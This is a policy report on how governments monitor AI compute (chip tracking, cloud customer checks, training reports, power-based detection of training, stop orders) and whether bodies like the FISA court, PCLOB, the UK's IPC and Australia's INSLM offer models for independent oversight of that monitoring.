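# Independent Authorization and Review Bodies as Models for Overseeing Compute Monitoring

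## What compute monitoring collects and what an independent overseer does

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from data, and for the largest models this takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. In compute monitoring, a government collects information about who holds, rents or uses large amounts of compute, and for what. The United States already gathers some of this through its export controls, and proposals now before Congress would go further and let officials block models they judge dangerous.

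An agency with such powers can misuse them by leaking a company's secrets, favoring one competitor over another, or expanding from counting chips to reading what people type. Secret surveillance poses a similar problem, and some governments have set up bodies outside their intelligence agencies to keep surveillance within the law. Four of those bodies, two American, one British and one Australian, offer years of evidence about which kinds of checks change what an agency does.

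### Why governments watch chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is easier to regulate than any other input to AI. Data and algorithms can be copied, and can't be taken back once they are public, whereas a chip is in one place and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Chips are also easy to count, and a data center full of them is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of power. Few companies make chips. In early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

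A government that wants to know who could build the most powerful models can start from a short list, but the list will probably grow. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a lucky case in which monitoring the world's 50 largest data centers would be enough, and a more likely one in which inspectors would need to cover much more.

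Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early technical design for monitoring AI training through its hardware. It notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same machines and differ at most in code and data. Much of the pressure for more intrusive monitoring comes from this difficulty.

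### Six steps, from sales records to stop orders

The proposals fall into six steps, roughly in order of how far they intrude:

1. Chip sales and location
2. Registration of large clusters
3. Identity of cloud customers
4. Reports of large training runs
5. Measurement or inspection of workloads
6. An order to stop a run

A government that tracks the sale and location of AI chips knows who bought them, how many, and where they are now. Shavit wanted chip-producing countries to account for every chip so that no one could secretly stockpile them, and Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" (companies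 that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to prove where their GPUs are. These records show how much a firm is investing in AI and contain almost no information about individuals. But Nvidia is a private company, so an overseer with authority only over government agencies would have no authority over its tracking.

A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work as one machine. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Trump administration later revoked, told companies to report the existence and location of their large clusters and the total computing power in each. A register of clusters helps distinguish companies that could train a leading model from those that merely own a lot of hardware. The register is also sensitive, because cloud companies often keep the location and capacity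 of their big sites private and the full list would be useful to a thief or saboteur.

Most AI developers rent their chips, so attention moved to the provider, meaning any company that carries, stores or processes other people's data, including a cloud company that rents out compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that these companies could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules, much as banks do against money laundering. "Know your customer" rules, which require identity checks on customers, come from banking. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a US Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 would have required cloud companies to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify the people who ultimately own an account.

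Here the records begin to describe people, and the threshold determines how many. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the executive order applied its main reporting duty, would have cost about $100 million at 2024 prices. No private individual or university lab was buying that much. A lower threshold would cover more people, and a more detailed log would reveal more about each of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies log all access and usage patterns under each user's identity, and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified. This goes well beyond an identity check because it creates a running record of behavior. Privacy rules may obstruct even milder versions, an objection that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026)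 takes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

A training report covers a particular project. Under the Commerce proposal, a cloud company would have told the government when a foreign customer set out to train a large model, how much computing power the run would use, when it would start and finish, and something about the model. A provider can do part of this without seeing anything private. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up the chip-hours a customer has used and gets a warning as the total nears the legal threshold.

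Even so, the reports would contain valuable commercial secrets. A rival could use the size of a training run to estimate the cost of catching up. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator collecting such reports from every leading developer would be a uniquely attractive target for spies, and staff who moved from the regulator to a competing firm could take the knowledge with them. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, found another problem in the 2024 draft. It required providers to report models according to their capabilities, including whether they could help with malicious cyber activity, without specifying how anyone would determine those capabilities. A provider cannot tell from an invoice what a model can do, so the reporting duty might require it to inspect the customer's data.

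Measuring and inspecting workloads (the jobs that chips are running) can be more or less intrusive. At the least intrusive end, Heim and colleagues argued that billing and basic technical data, most of which providers already have, can show how much compute a job has used and whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). The same data cannot show what a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a required safety test. Checking either requires access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets the customer prove these facts without revealing the code and data.

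Sensors outside the chip are a newer option and depend less on the operator's honesty. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. That October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated data. When the operator was not hiding training, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tested eight ways of hiding it, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded. At its strongest, this concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of measurements was still enough to detect at least 87 percent of such runs.

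In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used 23.4 hours of recordings of the current flowing into a real GPU. A model trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. The method is vulnerable if the operator secretly trains while making the reference recording of permitted work, because the monitor can then mistake training for normal work and miss it later. An inspector would probably have to supervise that recording, which means letting a government representative into the building.

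Other designs would collect more detailed information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would have a verifier capture all traffic in and out of a data center and keep a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that can later confirm that the traffic matches the work the operator declared. In Shavit's plan, software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would then test a random sample of chips to see whether the record accounts for the snapshots, using hashes to keep the model and its data confidential. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that on-chip monitoring would amount to a government-mandated security hole in every leading AI chip and, at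 worst, a way to surveil everything that runs on them. That objection is aimed at chips that examine computations for malicious use, a broader power than Shavit proposed. However, a law could expand his system to include that power after companies had already installed the equipment.

A stop order lets the government intervene as well as observe. The simplest version would instruct a cloud company to cut off a customer, which these companies can already do. Sastry and colleagues also considered chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their license, but were wary of the idea because a hacker or an abusive official could also disable the chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three proposals from American legislators that would let the government block dangerous models. Under one of them, the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to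 issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Its sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A stop order need not reveal anything about a firm, but it does delay the firm's work, and in a race between a few developers a lost month may be worth more than any later compensation.

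### What an overseer does

Sastry and colleagues saw that these powers would need restraint. They listed judicial review, advisory boards, inspectors general, whistleblower protections and public reports as possible safeguards, but did not elaborate on them. The first question in choosing among them is whether oversight should come before or after the agency acts. Prior authorization requires someone outside the agency to approve data collection or other action in advance. This can prevent a wrong, but the authorizer has to rely on what the agency expects to happen. After-the-fact review examines what an agency has already done, or how a law has worked. The reviewer can see what happened, but by then the data has been collected or the run has stopped.

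Prior authorization comes in two forms. An individual order, such as a warrant, names one target and is based on facts about that target. A program certification approves rules and procedures under which an agency picks many targets itself. For compute, an individual order might let inspectors into one company's data center on evidence of an undeclared training run, while a certification might approve a scheme for collecting reports on every run above a threshold. Either can lead to a directive, a binding government demand that a company help or hand over data. A compliance incident is a violation by the monitoring agency, not the monitored company, of the law, a court order or the agency's own approved procedures.

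The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) consists of American federal judges who rule in secret on government requests for intelligence surveillance. It has handled both individual orders and program certifications.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an American agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. It can examine classified material and make recommendations, but it cannot stop a program.

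Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC) is a senior judge who heads oversight of surveillance powers. Under the "double lock", a warrant needs both a minister's decision and a judge's approval. The Commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) reviews whether the country's security and counterterrorism laws remain necessary and proportionate. It leaves daily operations to other bodies.

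Three tests make it possible to compare such different institutions. The first is independence, which depends on who appoints, funds, and can dismiss the overseer. The second is access, or whether the overseer can see secret material directly or depends on what the agency chooses to show. The third is the record, or whether the agency has changed what it does because of the overseer. This test is the hardest to apply, because a court may approve nearly every request either as a rubber stamp or because the agency has learned to drop its weak requests before they reach a judge.

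### Where the comparison with surveillance is weak

Surveillance law is meant to protect private communications, often those of people who aren't suspected of anything. Compute records are mostly commercial, such as chip counts, invoices and electricity readings, and they concern few firms. This difference matters legally in the United States. Lu concludes that the government can probably require reports of objective figures such as processing power or training time. American courts give weaker constitutional protection to information that a person has given to a company, and usage figures may fall under that rule. However, Lu argues that forcing a provider to open encrypted content may be an unconstitutional search. If Lu is right, much of the routine monitoring would need no warrant, and an overseer for it would exist only if a legislature created one.

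Unlike ordinary surveillance targets, the firms usually know they are being monitored. They file many of the reports themselves and have lawyers to argue for them, whereas a person under secret surveillance can seldom object and needs the overseer to represent their interests. Large AI companies may even have too much influence. Sastry and colleagues worried that powerful corporations would turn compute controls to their own advantage. An overseer of compute monitoring would therefore have to notice when an agency is too lenient with a favored firm, which surveillance overseers have had less reason to look for.

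The difference shrinks as monitoring moves from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that monitoring each query to a model directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A query can contain a medical worry or a draft letter to a lawyer. An agency that collected such queries would hold private communications in the ordinary sense, and it would matter little to the people who wrote them that the agency got them from a cloud company under a compute law.

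## Who checks US export controls and cloud reporting today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips may leave the country and who may receive them. In 2024 BIS also published two proposals that would have given the government regular reports on cloud customers, training runs and clusters. Only the chip licensing is in force. Several bills are in Congress, and the White House has an arrangement with AI developers, but the government had not published the arrangement's terms by October 2026. How much a company can do about a demand for its records depends largely on which statute the government used, and it can do the least under export control law.

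### Chip licensing

An exporter that wants to ship an advanced AI chip to China must apply to BIS for a license, and the application names the buyer, the end user and the intended use. BIS can demand the exporter's records, issue subpoenas, and send officials abroad to check whether a shipment is where it should be. If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, BIS must ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the judge hears the company before ordering it to comply.

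The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review license applications and may object. If they disagree with Commerce, the dispute goes up through committees of officials and can reach the president. Their objections matter because they have their own technical staff and don't always share Commerce's interest in trade, but everyone involved works for the president. An exporter denied a license can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, and that decision is final.

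BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government used such a letter to require a license for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. The public found out because Nvidia had to warn its investors about the cost. BIS can loosen controls just as quickly. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse.

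In June 2026 Commerce used the same kind of letter on an AI developer. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the letter required Anthropic to get export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. A January 2025 rule had included such a control, but BIS abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. BIS thus used a letter to one firm to extend to models a power that the public knows mainly as a way of controlling hardware.

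### Why courts seldom review export controls

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version. It also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to strike it down if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from nearly all of this, as a 1979 law had done. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it can act first. Its first broad chip rules, issued in October 2022, took full effect within two weeks, though the comment period ran until the end of January 2023.

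Congress kept the ordinary procedure for penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine gets a formal hearing and then normal court review. A company accused of shipping chips without a license therefore has better access to a judge than one that obeyed the law and applied for a license but didn't get it.

A company can still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but this rarely succeeds because the company must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute. Showing that the decision was unreasonable isn't enough. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this test twice in July 2022. In one case, BIS had cited alleged forced labor when it put a Chinese subsidiary of the textile maker Esquel on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Esquel argued that the law did not allow a listing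 on human rights grounds, but the court refused to suspend the listing.

FedEx brought the other case, challenging penalties for carrying packages that broke export rules even when the carrier did not know what was in them. FedEx argued that it could not screen millions of packages, and lost. The decision is relevant to cloud companies because they also handle customers' data without inspecting it, and a future rule could hold them responsible in the same way.

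The 2018 law also requires BIS to withhold what it learns from license applications, required reports and investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The rule protects trade secrets, and without it companies would tell the government less. It also prevents outsiders from seeing whether BIS treats similar companies alike, because license decisions are confidential.

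As an exception, BIS must give the confidential information to a congressional committee with authority over export controls if the committee's chair or senior minority-party member asks for it. The committee can publish the information only if the full committee decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published such records in October 2021. They showed that in about five months BIS had approved licenses worth some $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei and nearly $42 billion for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. Few people outside the government had known that BIS was approving so many of these licenses.

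### The two reporting proposals of 2024

Under the January 2024 proposal, American cloud companies would have kept their foreign customers' identity records themselves and sent Commerce a yearly description of their procedures. Commerce could have asked for the records. The companies would also have reported foreign customers' large training runs to Commerce within 15 days. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or for whole countries.

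President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, on his last full day in office, and President Biden added the training reports in his 2023 order on AI. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it appears not to have issued one since. Trump's 2021 order was still in force after that revocation, so Commerce could finalize the identity checks without a new law.

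Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for national emergencies, rather than on export control law. When Commerce used the emergency statute against the video app TikTok in 2020, a federal judge in Washington blocked the restrictions, partly because the department had not properly considered milder alternatives. That argument is ordinary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a company could not have used it to challenge a decision under the Export Control Reform Act. A cloud company would therefore have had a fair chance to contest the 2024 rule. Its foreign customers would have had less chance, because they have few constitutional rights in the United States and might never have learned of a report.

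In September 2024 BIS proposed a separate rule that would have required AI developers and owners of large clusters to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above a set performance, including any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about matters such as safety tests and the protection of model weights, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

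For the quarterly reporting rule, BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. The act has its own confidentiality rule and exempts regulations from much of the usual procedure, but it lacks the broad exemption from court review found in export control law. BIS had not finished this rule either when the Biden order was revoked, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect them but did not change the statute, so another president could give the same instruction again.

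### A licensing system without a published rule

The Trump administration's substitute, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, is officially voluntary. It set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's action on export controls followed ten days later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice, and that experts across the political spectrum agree.

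The government had not released the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could share models with foreign governments. Since then, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

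This arrangement is harder to challenge than any of the formal rules because courts generally review final decisions, and a company that has agreed to a request may have no such decision to contest. If it declines, it risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

### Bills on chip location and remote access

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with, and Commerce could keep a record of where exported chips are and who is using them. The bill would give BIS more information about chips and their users, and the companies best placed to object would again be exporters that need its licenses.

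Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but mostly not when a customer uses it over the internet, so a Chinese company may be able to rent abroad a chip that it could not buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a wide margin in January 2026, would address this gap by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act. The exemption from court review for functions carried out under that Act would then automatically cover decisions about cloud access. A provider contesting an order to cut off a customer would face the test that Esquel failed.

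The AI OVERWATCH Act would add an outside check by requiring Commerce to notify two congressional committees before it licenses advanced chips for China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale, much as it can with large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The bill is meant to catch licenses that are too generous, so it would not help a company that BIS had treated too harshly. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

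### What Congress, auditors and judges can still do

Congressional committees have the strongest legal right to see BIS records, and they use it most when there is a scandal. Hashim and colleagues describe how, in early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told a reporter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Hearings like these can embarrass an agency into changing course, but they come long after the shipments. A chair from the president's party may also be reluctant to hold them, which makes the minority's right to request records valuable.

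The Commerce Department's inspector general audits BIS from inside the department and reports to both Congress and the secretary. The office can examine files that no court will see, but it can't reverse BIS's decisions. Its independence has looked weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

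The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is outside the president's control. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the Export Control Reform Act gives the GAO access to licensing information. It has the most independence and the best access of the existing overseers. But it studies programs and makes recommendations, usually at the request of Congress, and does not settle individual complaints. It published a review of the chip rules in December 2024, more than two years after BIS issued the first ones.

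Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the limits on their review. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, which the government was then restricting as an export. A developer might make a similar argument for model weights, but weights are long lists of numbers that no person can read, and a court could easily treat them differently. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would help most if the government demanded customers' encrypted content, as Lu has argued. Neither argument would be much help to a company that objects to reporting its chip counts or thinks BIS treated its competitor more favorably.

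### Three bills for a new regulator in Commerce

Three bills from 2026 would go beyond export controls and set up a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill from 2024, would also have put such an office in Commerce, but the 2026 bills differ from it in how much the regulator could do.

The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, has the most detailed public text. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Under the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this officer without needing the Senate's consent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) points out how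 little the bill does to establish the office. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and license the private auditors who assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer uses only internally.

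The bill requires auditors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must revoke the license of any auditor that loses that independence. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the GAO would also report every year on whether the auditors remain independent. These provisions protect the auditors from influence by AI companies but not by the Under Secretary, who decides whether they stay in business.

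Other parts of the July text do restrain the regulator. Its rules must go through normal notice and comment, unlike BIS's. It can raise the thresholds that determine which companies are covered but can't lower them, and every two years it must publish its reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. State attorneys general could also choose to receive companies' reports. The purpose would be to watch the companies, but a state official who saw no federal response to a serious incident report could ask why.

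Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of an AI safety package, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the bill would at least replace an unpublished framework with a public law. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organizations for testing.

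The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in Commerce, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into development, which could include compute. In the statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Representative Celeste Maloy welcomes "an outside set of eyes", but she is referring to review of the companies' work, not the government's. The sponsors promise due process in the statement but don't describe it. They are still asking for comments on the draft, so they could add more.

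As described by their sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals would create a body to oversee the new regulator. The closest thing to one is the GAO's yearly report on the auditors.

### Whether the regulator needs its own overseer

Governments routinely collect commercial secrets without creating a special body to oversee each collection. Tax authorities learn companies' profits before investors do, and drug regulators hold formulas worth billions of dollars. American banks send the Treasury millions of reports a year about suspicious transactions and may not tell the customers concerned. Inspectors general, the GAO and the ordinary courts oversee these systems, and the compute reports proposed in 2024 would be less personal than bank records. The companies involved can also afford good lawyers. Another overseer would be another office holding their secrets, and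 industry is already nervous about that. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports an objection that data-sharing rules in a June draft of AI legislation would put trade secrets at risk.

This argument is convincing for routine reports under a law that leaves the Administrative Procedure Act in place. A developer that thought a threshold was arbitrary could challenge it in public comments and then in court, and other companies would learn from the result. The banking example is less reassuring about leaks, because criminal penalties did not prevent a large one. A Treasury official gave a journalist thousands of confidential bank reports, which became the basis of news stories worldwide in 2020, and the official went to prison.

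Export controls differ in that they combine secrecy with weak court review. A company that receives a letter from BIS can't easily find out how the agency treats others, and can't make BIS defend its reasoning before a judge. It may not want to challenge the agency anyway, because it will need the same officials' approval for its next sale. Nvidia did not sue over controls on its H20 chip, and in August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in return for licenses. The deal raised serious legal questions, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. But the government and Nvidia both wanted the deal, and anyone else would have struggled to show the direct injury needed to sue.

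Congress could give companies more access to courts by narrowing the exemption in the 2018 law. That would help a company that BIS has treated badly, but it would help little when the agency and the company are both content. Checking those cases would require someone outside the department who can read the licenses and letters without waiting for a complaint. Congressional committees and the GAO have the legal right to do that now, but neither is assigned to do it regularly.

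## The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court: how it approves surveillance

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a binding letter without first showing it to a judge, but American intelligence agencies need approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for much of the surveillance they carry out inside the United States. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after a Senate investigation found that agencies had spied for decades on civil rights leaders and antiwar groups. The court's record shows how much a judge can check when reviewing an individual order or a program certification.

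### Who the judges are and whom they hear

The court has eleven members, all sitting federal trial judges. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses them without the involvement of the president or the Senate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, the court began with seven judges and grew to eleven in 2001, when Congress also required at least three of them to live within 20 miles of Washington. Judges serve for up to seven years, can't serve a second term, and keep their ordinary caseloads in their home courts. Each week one judge is on duty in Washington and handles most of the incoming work.

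The court is more independent than any of the bodies that now watch export controls. Its members have life tenure as federal judges, the judiciary pays them, and no agency can remove them. But until 2009 the court worked in the Justice Department's headquarters, as its then presiding judge told the Senate in a July 2013 letter (Walton, 2013). The department's lawyers bring all the government's requests, so the judges were working very close to the people they were checking.

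The Chief Justice's power to choose the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's judges is controversial. The Congressional Research Service (2014) recorded complaints that the process is partisan and lacks political accountability. The court's *Current and Past Members* (2026) lists eleven judges now serving. Chief Justice John Roberts chose all of them for this court, and Republican presidents appointed eight of them to the federal bench. This imbalance is weak evidence of biased rulings, because views on surveillance don't follow party lines very closely.

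Normally only the government appears before the court. Judges handle ordinary search warrants the same way, because a suspect who knew about a search could hide the evidence. Until 2015, FISA gave the court no way to invite outside views. Congress changed this after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The court can now appoint an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), usually a lawyer with a security clearance, to argue for privacy or explain a technology. It must do so when a request raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 added a similar rule for program certifications, with a further exception for when an appointment would cause undue delay.

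The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that the surveillance court appointed an amicus seven times in 2024, choosing from among five people, and never found an appointment inappropriate. The court received 352 applications that year, not counting certifications, so in nearly all of them the judge heard only the government's side. An amicus also doesn't represent the target and can't appeal.

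Appeals go to a three-judge Court of Review, whose members the Chief Justice also chooses, and then to the Supreme Court. The government can appeal a refusal, and a company can contest a directive. The target of an approved order can't appeal because they don't know about it. The FISC can refer a legal question to the Court of Review on its own initiative, but otherwise the system is better at correcting a judge who was too strict than one who was too lenient.

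### How the government gets an individual order

To wiretap or search a particular target, a federal officer writes an application and the Attorney General approves it. The officer must swear to the facts, describe the target and the information sought, say how long the surveillance will last, and propose rules limiting what the agency keeps about Americans.

The judge must then find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone, account or place the government wants to watch. Foreign powers include governments and international terrorist groups. An American generally counts as an agent only by knowingly taking part in something like spying or terrorism.

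Most of the review happens before the government files a final application. The government must send the court a draft at least seven days ahead. One of the court's lawyers reads it, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want more facts, a shorter period of surveillance, extra reporting or a hearing. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can then revise the application, argue for it at a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. At a hearing, the judge can question the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency requesting the surveillance.

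James Boasberg, who presided over the court until 2021, gave the example of a judge asking how the government can be sure that the target, and not the target's wife, will be using a computer (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). Such a question can protect someone who has done nothing wrong, but a judge can ask it only because the application is about one person and one machine.

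The court enforced the same requirement in January 2025, when it refused the FBI's proposed use of a classified surveillance technique, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The government had not shown probable cause, as FISA requires, that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to watch.

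An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, after which the government must apply again to continue the surveillance. The Attorney General can approve up to a year of monitoring without a court order if it targets channels that only foreign powers use and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. The Attorney General can also let urgent surveillance begin before the court has ruled.

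ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 278 individual orders in 2025, covering about 606 targets. Of those, 49 were Americans, a term that here includes permanent residents and some companies.

### How a program certification works

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA to cover foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. An agency could target anyone it reasonably believed was a foreigner outside the United States and likely to have or receive foreign intelligence, which includes information bearing on American foreign policy. The target did not have to be a spy or a terrorist. The section has since lapsed, but the program still runs on its last approval.

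Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence signed one or more certifications describing the kinds of intelligence they wanted. By 2025 these covered foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking. They also submitted three sets of rules:

- Targeting procedures set out how an agency checks that someone is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful information.
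- Minimization procedures limit what an agency may keep and share, especially about Americans, whose messages it collects when they write to a target.
- Querying procedures limit when an analyst may search the stored messages, for instance by typing in an American's name.

The government usually sent a draft about a month before the final version, and the court then had 30 days to rule. The judge decided whether the certification was complete and whether the rules satisfied FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The judge also considered how well the agencies had followed their earlier rules, using their reports of compliance incidents. An approval lasted up to a year. If the rules fell short, the government had to correct them within 30 days or give up the collection they covered.

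No judge then approved the individual targets. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI picked an email address or phone number and wrote down why its user qualified as a target, and a provider that had received a directive had to hand over the messages. Justice Department lawyers reviewed every NSA choice afterward. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, roughly 577 times as many as under individual orders. The number of people may be somewhat smaller, because ODNI counts two email addresses as two targets unless it knows that one person uses both.

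The balance between the two procedures has shifted since 2017. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* lists 1,437 individual orders and 129,080 Section 702 targets for that year. By 2025, individual orders had fallen by about four-fifths and Section 702 targets had nearly tripled. ODNI attributes such changes in general to world events, technology and government priorities, so it is hard to tell whether agencies moved cases from one procedure to the other.

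The court could still change how the program worked. In February 2025 it refused the first certification for drug trafficking. FISA treats information about an American as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to a purpose such as national defense, while information about a foreigner need only relate to such a purpose. The court wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to state the stricter standard. The government rewrote them, and the court approved the certification on April 9. One ruling had changed how two agencies handled Americans' data across a whole program, which individual orders could not have done. But nobody outside the executive branch had checked beforehand whether a given email address belonged to the right person.

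The 2024 law also expanded which companies could receive a directive. It added any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Many data centers that rent out compute seem to fit that description, so the government might not have needed a new compute law to obtain customers' messages from them.

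### Whether the court is a rubber stamp

For most of its history, the court rejected very few applications. The Washington Times (2018) reported 21 rejections in the roughly 40 years before President Trump first took office. American Press' *FISA court based in Washington, has 11 judges* reports nine full rejections in 2016 alone. If the 21 include those nine, the court had rejected about a dozen applications in all the earlier years.

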